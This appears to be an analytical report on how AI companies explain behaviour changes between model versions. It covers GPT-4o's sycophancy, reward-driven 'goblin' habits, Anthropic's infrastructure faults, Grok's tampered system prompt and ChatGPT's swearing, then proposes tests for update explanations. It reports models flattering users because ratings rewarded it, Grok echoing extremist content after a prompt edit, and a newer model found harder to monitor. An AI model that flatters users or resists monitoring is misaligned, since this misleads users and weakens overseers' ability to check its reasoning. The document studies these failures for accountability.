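In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison called this "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account that followed on 2 May. In that account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which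 had been limiting flattery. Ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the flattery, since OpenAI says the previous version gave more balanced answers. But the rollback reversed every change in the update, so it can't show that the ratings were responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says each change "may have played a part". It also says that memory made flattery worse in some cases but not, as far as it knew, in general.

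With three changes, the developer could train all eight combinations and measure flattery in each resulting model. OpenAI does not report an experiment like this. It says each change had looked beneficial individually, but it had no pre-release test for flattery, so those results don't rule out that one change alone increased it. The thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that it was the main one.

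A successful fix is weak evidence about the cause of a problem. OpenAI says its temporary fix, a new system prompt, quickly reduced much of the harm, but the company traces the problem to training. An outsider who saw the flattery decline after the prompt changed could easily have concluded that the old prompt had caused it.

OpenAI explains much more fully why it released the update. The model generally did well on the company's standard behavioural tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their responses with other users'. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery as such. OpenAI decided to trust the favourable test results over these impressions.

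The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had used the same kind of rating as a reward in training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on ratings makes the model more flattering and also improves its test results. The testers' unease was valuable partly because it didn't come from user ratings.

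OpenAI promised to describe the known limitations of future updates, and a more recent update shows how detailed such documentation can be. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI updated ChatGPT's free model, GPT-6 Luna, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. OpenAI compared the new version with the one from 7 October and found more factual errors on all six of its measures. In its health tests, answers became about 12% shorter and the main score, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A mental health score fell by 3.05 points, from 51.73 to 48.68. That fall is probably real, because the new mental health score has a standard error of about 0.97 and, if the old one's was similar, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points.

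These figures show that the two versions differ, and they give outsiders far more information than OpenAI released about GPT-4o at the time. They don't show whether the extra errors came from training for shorter answers, training against flattery or something else in the update. To separate the effects of the first two, OpenAI could train one version only to be brief and another only to flatter less.

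### The goblins

OpenAI's investigation of its models' goblin metaphors went further, because the company looked at the reward signals. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 led to another investigation. It found that the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

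If the other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3% of mentions, the rate of mentions in Nerdy responses was higher by a factor of

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

A ratio of 78 is too large to ignore, but it has several possible explanations. People who choose the Nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to use language playfully, which could lead it to mention goblins without any special training. Another possibility is that training rewarded the model for mentioning goblins.

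To investigate the last possibility, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in what people ask about as an explanation for the result. The audit also identifies something in training that would push the model towards goblins, whereas the usage figures show only where goblins appeared.

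OpenAI doesn't state how many datasets there were, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 in favour of creatures. A fair coin would come up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. So even with so few datasets, chance would be an unlikely explanation, provided the datasets were independent.

The audit does not show which qualities the reward favoured. Answers with goblins may also have been funnier or more informal, and the reward may have favoured those qualities. OpenAI could have checked by taking an answer with "a little goblin in your code", replacing the phrase with "a little bug in your code" and scoring both versions. If the scores were the same, the word itself had not raised the score. It could still have become more common, because training makes everything in a highly rated answer more likely, including words that did not contribute to the score.

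OpenAI next had to explain why the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it would also roughly triple without it, from 0.02% to 0.06%. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present, so it concluded that the habit had spread to answers without the prompt.

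This is fairly strong evidence, although something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. The best check would be to repeat the run without the Nerdy reward. If goblins became just as common without the prompt in that run, the habit could not have spread from Nerdy training. OpenAI does not describe such a run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next through supervised fine-tuning on existing models' answers. If reinforcement learning makes a model mention goblins more often, a model fine-tuned on its answers will mention them even more. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

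The system prompt alone also does not easily explain the mentions of goblins. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The prompt evidently made these mentions more frequent, but the weights could also produce them without it.

Finding goblins in the fine-tuning data is weaker evidence than the reward audit. It shows that the data could have taught GPT-5.5 the habit, but not how much of the habit it caused. Influence functions could estimate that, since supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed list of examples, and so could retraining GPT-5.5 with those examples rewritten. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Even if a later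 model mentions goblins less often, outsiders won't know which fix worked.

Before OpenAI explained the problem, outsiders could see part of it in the published system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. As Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports, the prompt contained two instructions not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Readers could infer that OpenAI was trying to suppress a habit, but not that a personality reward had encouraged it.

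OpenAI's published explanation included a command that removes the instruction from Codex, so anyone with access could run the same weights with and without it. Outsiders can rarely change a single part of a commercial system this way. Comparing the outputs would show how well the instruction suppresses mentions of goblins, and any mentions that appeared without it would have to come from the weights or the rest of the prompt.

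### Serving faults at Anthropic

Users began complaining about Claude in August 2025. In September, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed the complaints to three overlapping faults in how the company ran its models.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
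| Corrupted output | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty token selection | The software that finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned the wrong ones | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, from late August | Rollbacks from 4 September |

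The routing fault first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August, intended to spread work across servers, increased this share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some users had a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

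The last fault can make a chatbot give an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. Suppose the weights give "call" a probability of 0.7, "rest" 0.2 and "drink" 0.1. If the software drops the most probable token before choosing, the other two probabilities rise to about 0.67 and 0.33, and the chatbot advises rest two times in three. An investigator who examined only the weights would still find that calling an ambulance was by far the most probable advice.

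Anthropic had come across a related problem in December 2024, when a mismatch in numerical precision sometimes made the most probable token disappear, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The removal exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. Both faults were present before August, so the change that exposed the problem was separate from the faults themselves.

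The evidence for the compiler fault is the best in any of these accounts. Anthropic's engineers isolated it by showing that the same short piece of code returned wrong results on Google's chips and correct ones on ordinary processors. The fault was harder to reproduce in a live model because it came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it had only complaints from users that were consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

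The differences between platforms also suggest that the weights were not the cause, since new weights would presumably have changed the answers on every platform. Customers could use Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. The corrupted output and faulty token selection did not affect Amazon's and Google's services. The routing fault did, but it reached at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service.

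This evidence doesn't fully support Anthropic's claim that infrastructure faults alone caused the problems users reported. Anthropic doesn't show how many complaints each fault explains, and some users may have had bad answers for ordinary reasons. Outsiders also can't check its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The detailed account of the faults makes that statement more believable, but finding three faults doesn't prove that nothing else was wrong.

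Anthropic's routine tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a strange token, and still completes the task. The overlapping faults also made the problem harder to diagnose. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which seemed routine. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, although users' reports helped them isolate the faults. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run tests continuously on the systems customers use.

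### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed edits to the system prompt when its chatbot Grok misbehaved in 2025. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to innocuous questions on the social network X. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said it had reversed the change and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's usual review.

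This explanation fits the behaviour well. A line in the prompt accompanies every message, so it can affect answers to unrelated questions as soon as someone adds it. Training can also make a habit spread to unrelated questions, as happened with the goblins, but would be less likely to cause such a sudden change unless xAI had released a new model at the same time. xAI's statement gives a time, a mechanism and a reversal, but no comparison of answers to the same questions with and without the line.

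xAI has left other parts of the story unclear. The Decoder (2025) notes that it had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, and that it did not say whether the May change also caused Grok to question the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The company then put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now compare published versions line by line, but they have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok uses. A list of edits also can't tell them why an employee made one.

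In July, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR he wasn't surprised, because developers first train language models on unfiltered text from the internet (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). He said the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

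Hall's point limits the claim that the weights were not to blame. If only the prompt changed, the prompt explains why Grok behaved differently from the week before. But another model might have followed the same directive without praising Hitler, and that difference would come from training. xAI could test this by giving the July prompt to several models. Deleting the directive is the quickest fix, but the model might respond just as badly to a different one.

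### ChatGPT's swearing

In August 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT was swearing more. *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift* (Jordan News, relaying a Business Insider report) describes a recipe with an expletive in the line about sliced green onions. OpenAI declined to comment and does not appear to have published an explanation since.

The timing suggests that the new models contributed to the swearing. On 6 August, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default for free users that week and that paying users would get an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Insider found that the swearing began at about the same time as the switch to Luna. In the announcement, OpenAI promised more focused answers and a more consistent tone but didn't mention swearing.

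The same announcement said that free users would get unlimited text chats the following week. More chats would produce more sweary answers to post online, even if ChatGPT swore at the same rate as before. Screenshots also encourage other people to look for examples. None of the reports includes a count of swearing per thousand answers before and after the switch, so the size of the change is unknown.

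Some journalists thought they had found the cause of ChatGPT's swearing in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* points out that OpenAI had just updated the document. The Model Spec treats avoiding profanity as a guideline that context can override, such as when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The article's author had said "God damn" in his own chat before ChatGPT used a stronger word, and he admits that he doesn't know whether OpenAI meant to make ChatGPT swear more.

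The document can explain why swearing is possible, but it doesn't account well for a sudden increase. The pirate example already appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), published that February, so the same permission had existed for about 18 months. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT dice più parolacce* dates the new edition to 18 August 2026 and says that screenshots had been circulating for weeks, although it accepts the document as the explanation.

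The Model Spec could still be indirectly relevant. OpenAI trains its models to follow it, and might have trained Luna on a revised version before publishing it. Or OpenAI might have made the model better at adapting to a user's style, so that an old permission in the Spec had more effect. Both are guesses, and telling them apart would require OpenAI's training records.

Outsiders have better evidence that the user's style matters. Several people said they thought ChatGPT was imitating them, and the amount of swearing seemed to vary from person to person. A tester could check this by using new accounts with no saved history to send polite and profane versions of the same questions to the old and new models. If the rate of swearing stayed at 0.1% for polite questions but rose from 2% to 8% for profane ones, the update would have changed how strongly ChatGPT mirrors its users but not its default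 manner. If both rates rose by the same factor, a general increase in swearing would be more likely.

Even this experiment would not separate the weights from the system prompt, because OpenAI could have changed both on the same day. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company kept July versions of Sol and Luna in Codex and ChatGPT Work while it introduced August versions in ordinary chat, so the two could be compared. If only the August versions swore, their extra training could be the cause. But the products may also use different system prompts, and people ask a coding tool different questions, so OpenAI would have to run both versions with the same system prompt and questions to find out.

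A broader study in November led to another hypothesis. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that the analysis firm Vals searched transcripts from 102 models for a short list of swear words. It found none in the transcripts from 88 of the models, but found them in more than 8% of those from Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro. Nearly all the swearing was in the models' chains of thought. Runs that contained swearing succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 39% for all runs. Connor Frank, who wrote the report, suspects that developers are training models on harder tasks and that models swear when they get stuck, but he says he doesn't fully understand the cause.

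Frank's theory doesn't fit ChatGPT's recipes very well, because describing sliced onions is not a hard task and the swearing appeared in answers that users could read. Training on difficult problems may still have made profanity more common in general, and some of it may have carried over into ordinary conversation, much as goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Only OpenAI could check this the way it checked the goblins, by using each of its reward signals to score answers to the same task with and without swearing. Outsiders can no longer repeat the original comparison on the free service's default model, because OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna there on 7 October.

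## Testing an explanation of a change

Most people can't check a company's account of an update, but they can ask what the account lets them do that they couldn't do before. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked this about explanations of single models, at levels of testing that range from real users doing real tasks to no users. The table below extends those levels to explanations of a change between two versions. Its tests are proposals, not established protocols, and the last column lists the closest published work.

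| Level | Test for two versions | Comparison needed | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users, real task | Does the explanation help a release team decide whether to ship an update, or a user decide when to rely on the new version? | Similar people with the same information but no explanation | Studies of how people cope with updates |
| Lay people, simplified task | Given the old answer and the explanation, can people predict which answers will change? | People who see example answers from both versions but no explanation | Prediction tests on single models, and an experiment with agents in a simple game |
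| No people | Does the method find a planted change, report nothing for identical versions and name an intervention that reverses the change? | Interventions of the same size chosen at random | Tests of model diffing, patching and steering |

### Predicting which answers will change

Forward simulation adapts well to updates. Suppose a company explains that its April chatbot is more likely than the March one to recommend rest when users play down their symptoms. A researcher collects 100 new messages, and the two versions give different advice on 10 of them. A participant reads the explanation, then sees each message with its March answer and flags the ones where she expects the April advice to differ. These are her invented results:

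| | Advice changed | Advice stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 |

Her accuracy is (8 + 81) ÷ 100, or 89%. Someone who ignored the explanation and always answered "no change" would score 90%. When an update leaves most of the advice alone, people can get high plain accuracy without predicting any of the changes.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the success rate on messages where the advice changed and the success rate on the others:

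balanced accuracy = ½ × (8/10 + 81/90) = 85%

Always answering "no change" gives ½ × (0/10 + 90/90) = 50%, and so does flagging every message.

The researcher also needs to know how well people do without the explanation, since they might guess from common sense that messages about vague symptoms are the most likely to get new advice. If people with no explanation average 70%, the explanation has added 15 points. A stricter comparison would give another group a few pairs of March and April answers to study, because people may be able to work out the pattern from those. A third group could read a plausible but false explanation, such as that the April version recommends rest to younger users. If that group did as well as the people who read the true explanation, the content of the true explanation probably wasn't what helped.

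The test messages have to be new, because otherwise an explanation could earn a perfect score by listing the ten for which the advice changed. The researcher should also sample each version several times per message, so that run-to-run variation isn't counted as a change. She should ask participants to predict the new advice as well, because someone could flag the right messages but wrongly expect the April version to treat mild chest pain as more urgent.

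Ten changed messages are too few for a precise result. A participant who catches 8 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because they would all judge the same ten messages. The researcher could instead use 50 messages that changed and 50 that didn't. With the same success rates, the participant's accuracy and balanced accuracy would both be 85%.

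However, 40 of her 45 flags would then be right (89%), compared with 8 of 17 (47%) in the original set. If only 1% of real messages got new advice, about 7% of her flags would be right. An even split is better for measuring what people have learned from an explanation, and a realistic split is better for estimating how many false alarms they would raise at work.

### Tests without people

Google DeepMind's team has tried its diffing agents on planted changes and on identical copies of a model, with fairly encouraging results. An explanation method should pass both tests, because a method that never reports a difference would pass on identical copies, and one that lists a hundred differences for every pair would probably include the planted one.

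A harder test is to name an intervention that reverses the change. Restoring the whole March version would always work, but it explains nothing. The researcher can rule out this answer by planting a harmful change and a useful one together, then asking for an intervention that removes only the harmful one.

Suppose an update makes the chatbot too relaxed about chest pain in 10 messages and corrects its mistakes about drug doses in 20 others. The proposed explanation is that a new line in the system prompt caused the relaxed advice. If deleting the line restores the old advice in 9 of the 10 chest-pain messages and leaves 19 of the 20 corrections in place, the explanation has good support. If deleting it also brings back 15 of the dosing mistakes, the line was responsible for most of the corrections too, and the explanation is incomplete.

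Researchers don't yet know whether the methods that do best on these tests also produce the explanations that help people most. They could find out by scoring twenty explanations of planted changes on both the tests and how much they help people, then comparing the rankings. Until then, a good score on planted changes is evidence that a method can find differences, but only weak evidence that a doctor or a release manager will understand its reports.

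### Deciding whether to release an update

Real updates are awkward material for testing a release team, because a company that blocks an update rarely learns what would have happened if it had shipped it. Researchers could instead give the team 20 candidate updates, ten of them with a planted harmful change, and ask which ones to block. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Harmful updates blocked | Harmless updates blocked | Balanced accuracy |
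|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 70% |
| Test results and explanations | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 65% |

The explanations have made the team more cautious and slightly worse at telling good updates from bad ones. The company might still prefer this. If shipping a harmful update is ten times as bad as delaying a harmless one, the total loss falls from 4 × 10 + 2 = 42 units to 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. But a simple warning to be careful might have reduced the loss just as much, so another group should get the warning without the explanations.

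Release teams can have useful evidence of a problem and still set it aside. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o even though some of its testers felt that something was slightly off. This kind of experiment could show whether a more specific explanation of the problem would change such decisions.

### How people cope with updates

Explanations of updates would matter less if people noticed changes by themselves. In an online experiment reported in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), Mohanty, Lim and Luther asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face-recognition software. Each person did eight searches. Each search used either a model from 2017 or a more accurate one from 2021, chosen at random, and afterwards the participant said whether the model had changed since the last search.

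The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one returned 20, yet participants were right about whether the model had changed only 48.87% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't, so their balanced accuracy was about 48%.

The task was difficult partly because most searches used a new photograph, so the results would have looked different anyway. Chatbot users have the same problem, since they rarely send the same message twice. Participants seemed to judge mainly by how accurate each search felt, and the number of results made no significant difference. On average, they rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. People can apparently sense that a tool is working better or worse but still be unable to tell whether anyone has changed it.

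An unnoticed change can cause losses even when the new model is better. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether boxes were defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the box checked with perfect accuracy, which earned nothing. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every judgement earned nothing on average, and players could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong.

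After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, Marvin now made mistakes only on boxes it had already been getting wrong, and these players did better after the update. For others, it began to make mistakes on boxes it used to get right. These players did worse than if there had been no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

As an extreme example, suppose a player has learned exactly which 20 of every 100 boxes Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its judgement on the other 80 and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. After the update, Marvin gets those 20 right but makes 15 mistakes among the 80 she trusts. If she carries on as before, she earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If someone told her exactly where Marvin now fails, she could earn 85 × 4 = 340 cents, so an accurate explanation of the update would be worth 340 − 20 = 320 cents per 100 boxes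 to her.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

In the extreme case, compatibility is 65 ÷ 80, or 0.81. It can be much lower after ordinary retraining. The researchers took a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital and retrained it on 5,000 examples instead of 200. The new model ranked patients by risk better, but its compatibility with the old one was only 0.40. They found that developers can often make an update more compatible, with little loss of accuracy, by adding a penalty for new errors during training. They also suggest that explaining how the model has changed could help users with any remaining incompatibility, but they did not test this.

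Their game would suit such a test well. Researchers could tell some players in one sentence about Marvin's new mistakes, tell others only that Marvin had improved, and compare the two groups' earnings. The result might not carry over to chatbots, because users often never find out whether an answer was right and so can't relearn when to trust the chatbot. An explanation might therefore help chatbot users even more than it helps the players.

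Showing people the new version's explanations next to the old one's is unlikely to be enough. In *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), people used an AI to help them judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. The AI's explanations changed halfway through, but its recommendations were the same for everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from the explanations.

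Participants noticed that the explanations had changed, but there was no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the AI's advice. In the loan task, where lay people have some idea of what matters, participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the new explanations fitted common beliefs better, and less when they fitted them worse. A company that tested its explanation of an update by asking users whether they were satisfied could therefore get a good result by telling them what they already believed.

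### An experiment on judging updates

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) comes closest to testing explanations of a change with human participants. It used a simple computer game in which an agent moved around a board, gaining points for blue and green balls and losing them for red balls, lava and every step. Participants watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The system then chose, from a set of pre-trained agents, the one that best matched the corrections and proposed it as an update. This happened five times. Most participants could accept or reject each update, and the researchers had told them that an update might make the agent worse.

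The study divided its 280 participants into four groups. One group was told only that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update for them. The other three groups watched the old and new versions play side by side. The first of these watched them on the board where the participant had just made corrections, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

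When an update made the agent worse across 18 test boards, people who saw the board with the greatest difference made the right choice 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board did so only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. Solomon and colleagues report harmful updates separately, which is useful for the same reason that balanced accuracy is. In the group that had no choice, 65% of the updates were improvements across the test boards, so a person who accepted every update would have looked fairly competent.

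The participants' opinions did not match these results. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations was about the same in all three groups that saw them, but people who had seen the familiar board were more likely to say that it helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. They were partly right, because they were the best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but they couldn't tell whether it had improved elsewhere.

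At the end, each participant chose whether to play a round for a bonus herself or let the agent play it. In the group that had seen the greatest differences, and only in that group, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. So the demonstrations may have helped people decide when to rely on the agent as well as which version to keep. There is weaker evidence that they made people more willing to rely on it, since the difference was clearly significant only in comparison with the random boards.

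This method would be harder to use for a chatbot. The researchers used an agreed scoring rule both to choose the board and to decide whether an update was an improvement, but nobody has such a rule for every message a chatbot might receive. The largest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gained one point on each of 17 boards and lost ten on an eighteenth, it would be seven points better in total, but the demonstration would show only the loss. Finally, the participants saw how the agent's behaviour had changed, but not why. That may be enough for a user deciding whether to accept an update, but a developer who has to repair it needs to know the cause.

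### When the updated system is a companion

Research on chatbot users has mostly been about how updates affect them emotionally. In a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates (described in Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard Gazette). In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o.

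The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026) reports that a language model classified the posts and that two of the researchers checked 350 of them by hand. Negative posts about Replika were above their earlier level on 29 of the 30 days after the update.

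Replika made its change without warning, while OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance, but the study can't show that the announcement made the change easier for users. Replika is designed for intimate relationships and ChatGPT mostly isn't, the two updates removed different things, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. A company could test whether advance explanation helps by giving a randomly chosen group of users a fuller explanation before an update and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Even then, distress would be a poor measure of whether the explanation was accurate, because someone can understand why her companion has changed and still be miserable about it.

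An explanation could meet a practical need for some of these users. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, reports that updates can disrupt a companion's behaviour and that users try to preserve the relationship, for example by telling the companion how to behave. Researchers could test an explanation on this real task by comparing how many users restore the behaviour they want with and without being told what changed. An explanation could do little, however, for someone whose companion depended on a feature that the company had removed.

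None of these studies of updates gave people an explanation of why a chatbot had changed and then measured what they could do with it. The best evidence on how people judge updates comes from studies of a game, a photo search and simple classifiers.

### Release notes, system cards and transition reports

The same tests can be applied to the documents developers already publish about their updates, though the judgements here come from reading those documents, not from experiments. A release note that describes an update only in general terms usually does badly on the prediction test. When OpenAI announced its August 2026 models, it promised more focused answers and a more consistent tone, which would not have helped a reader predict which of 100 answers would now contain swearing. Announcements to companion users may be no better, since *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes some of them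 as "boilerplate".

Users may also dispute a claim in a release note. According to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but people with AI companions said the new ones didn't communicate in the same way. OpenAI could test its claim by showing these users unlabelled answers from GPT-4o and a newer model to the same messages. If they could reliably pick out GPT-4o, the company would have reproduced at most part of what they valued.

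Detailed measurements are more useful. From OpenAI's figures for its October update to GPT-6 Luna, a reader could predict shorter answers and somewhat worse health advice on average, which could be a good reason to rely less on the new version for medical questions. But the averages don't show which medical questions now get worse answers, so they would probably add little to a reader's balanced accuracy on individual messages. They also don't show what a developer could undo to restore the old scores.

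System cards can similarly help people adjust how much they rely on a model. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra directly with its predecessor and found Astra harder to monitor, which gives a safety team a reason to trust Astra's chain of thought less. The finding doesn't show which setting or stage of training the team would have to reverse.

In *Position*, Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a more ambitious document called a transition report. It would summarise how behaviour changed between two versions, where in the model the change appears to be, how uncertain the findings are, any known failures and what happened when the developer tested the suspected cause. A standard card for each version would record how the developer produced it, which of the ten criteria the explanation meets and what is still unknown. Companies would have to compare versions in this way before releasing any material update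 to a high-stakes system, and regulators could require similar reports for substantial changes.

A complete transition report would do much better than a release note would on the tests that don't involve people, because it would include causal tests and the material needed to repeat them. How well it would prevent bad releases depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. Ciaperoni and colleagues set this threshold at 50 percentage points in one of their illustrations. By that standard, a medical chatbot could go from recommending urgent care in 90% of emergencies to 41% without triggering an explanation. The number is only an example, but a company choosing its own threshold would have a reason to set it high.

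Ciaperoni and colleagues give less attention to whether people can use the explanations. They want researchers to build shared benchmarks from model versions with known changes, and to judge explanations by their consistency, their robustness and how well they hold up under interventions, but they propose no test with readers. An explanation could meet all these standards and still leave a hospital manager unable to say which patients will now get different advice.

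One remedy would be for each report to include predictions. Before seeing the new version's answers to a set of fresh messages, the company would state which answers it expects to change and how. An outside evaluator would choose the messages, since the company could otherwise pick ones that suit its explanation. The evaluator would also give the report to a group of intended readers and ask them to predict the changes. If the company predicts well and the readers don't, the explanation may be right but badly written. If both predict badly, the explanation is probably wrong. The evaluator would need access to both versions, so the company would have to keep the old one available until the tests were finished.
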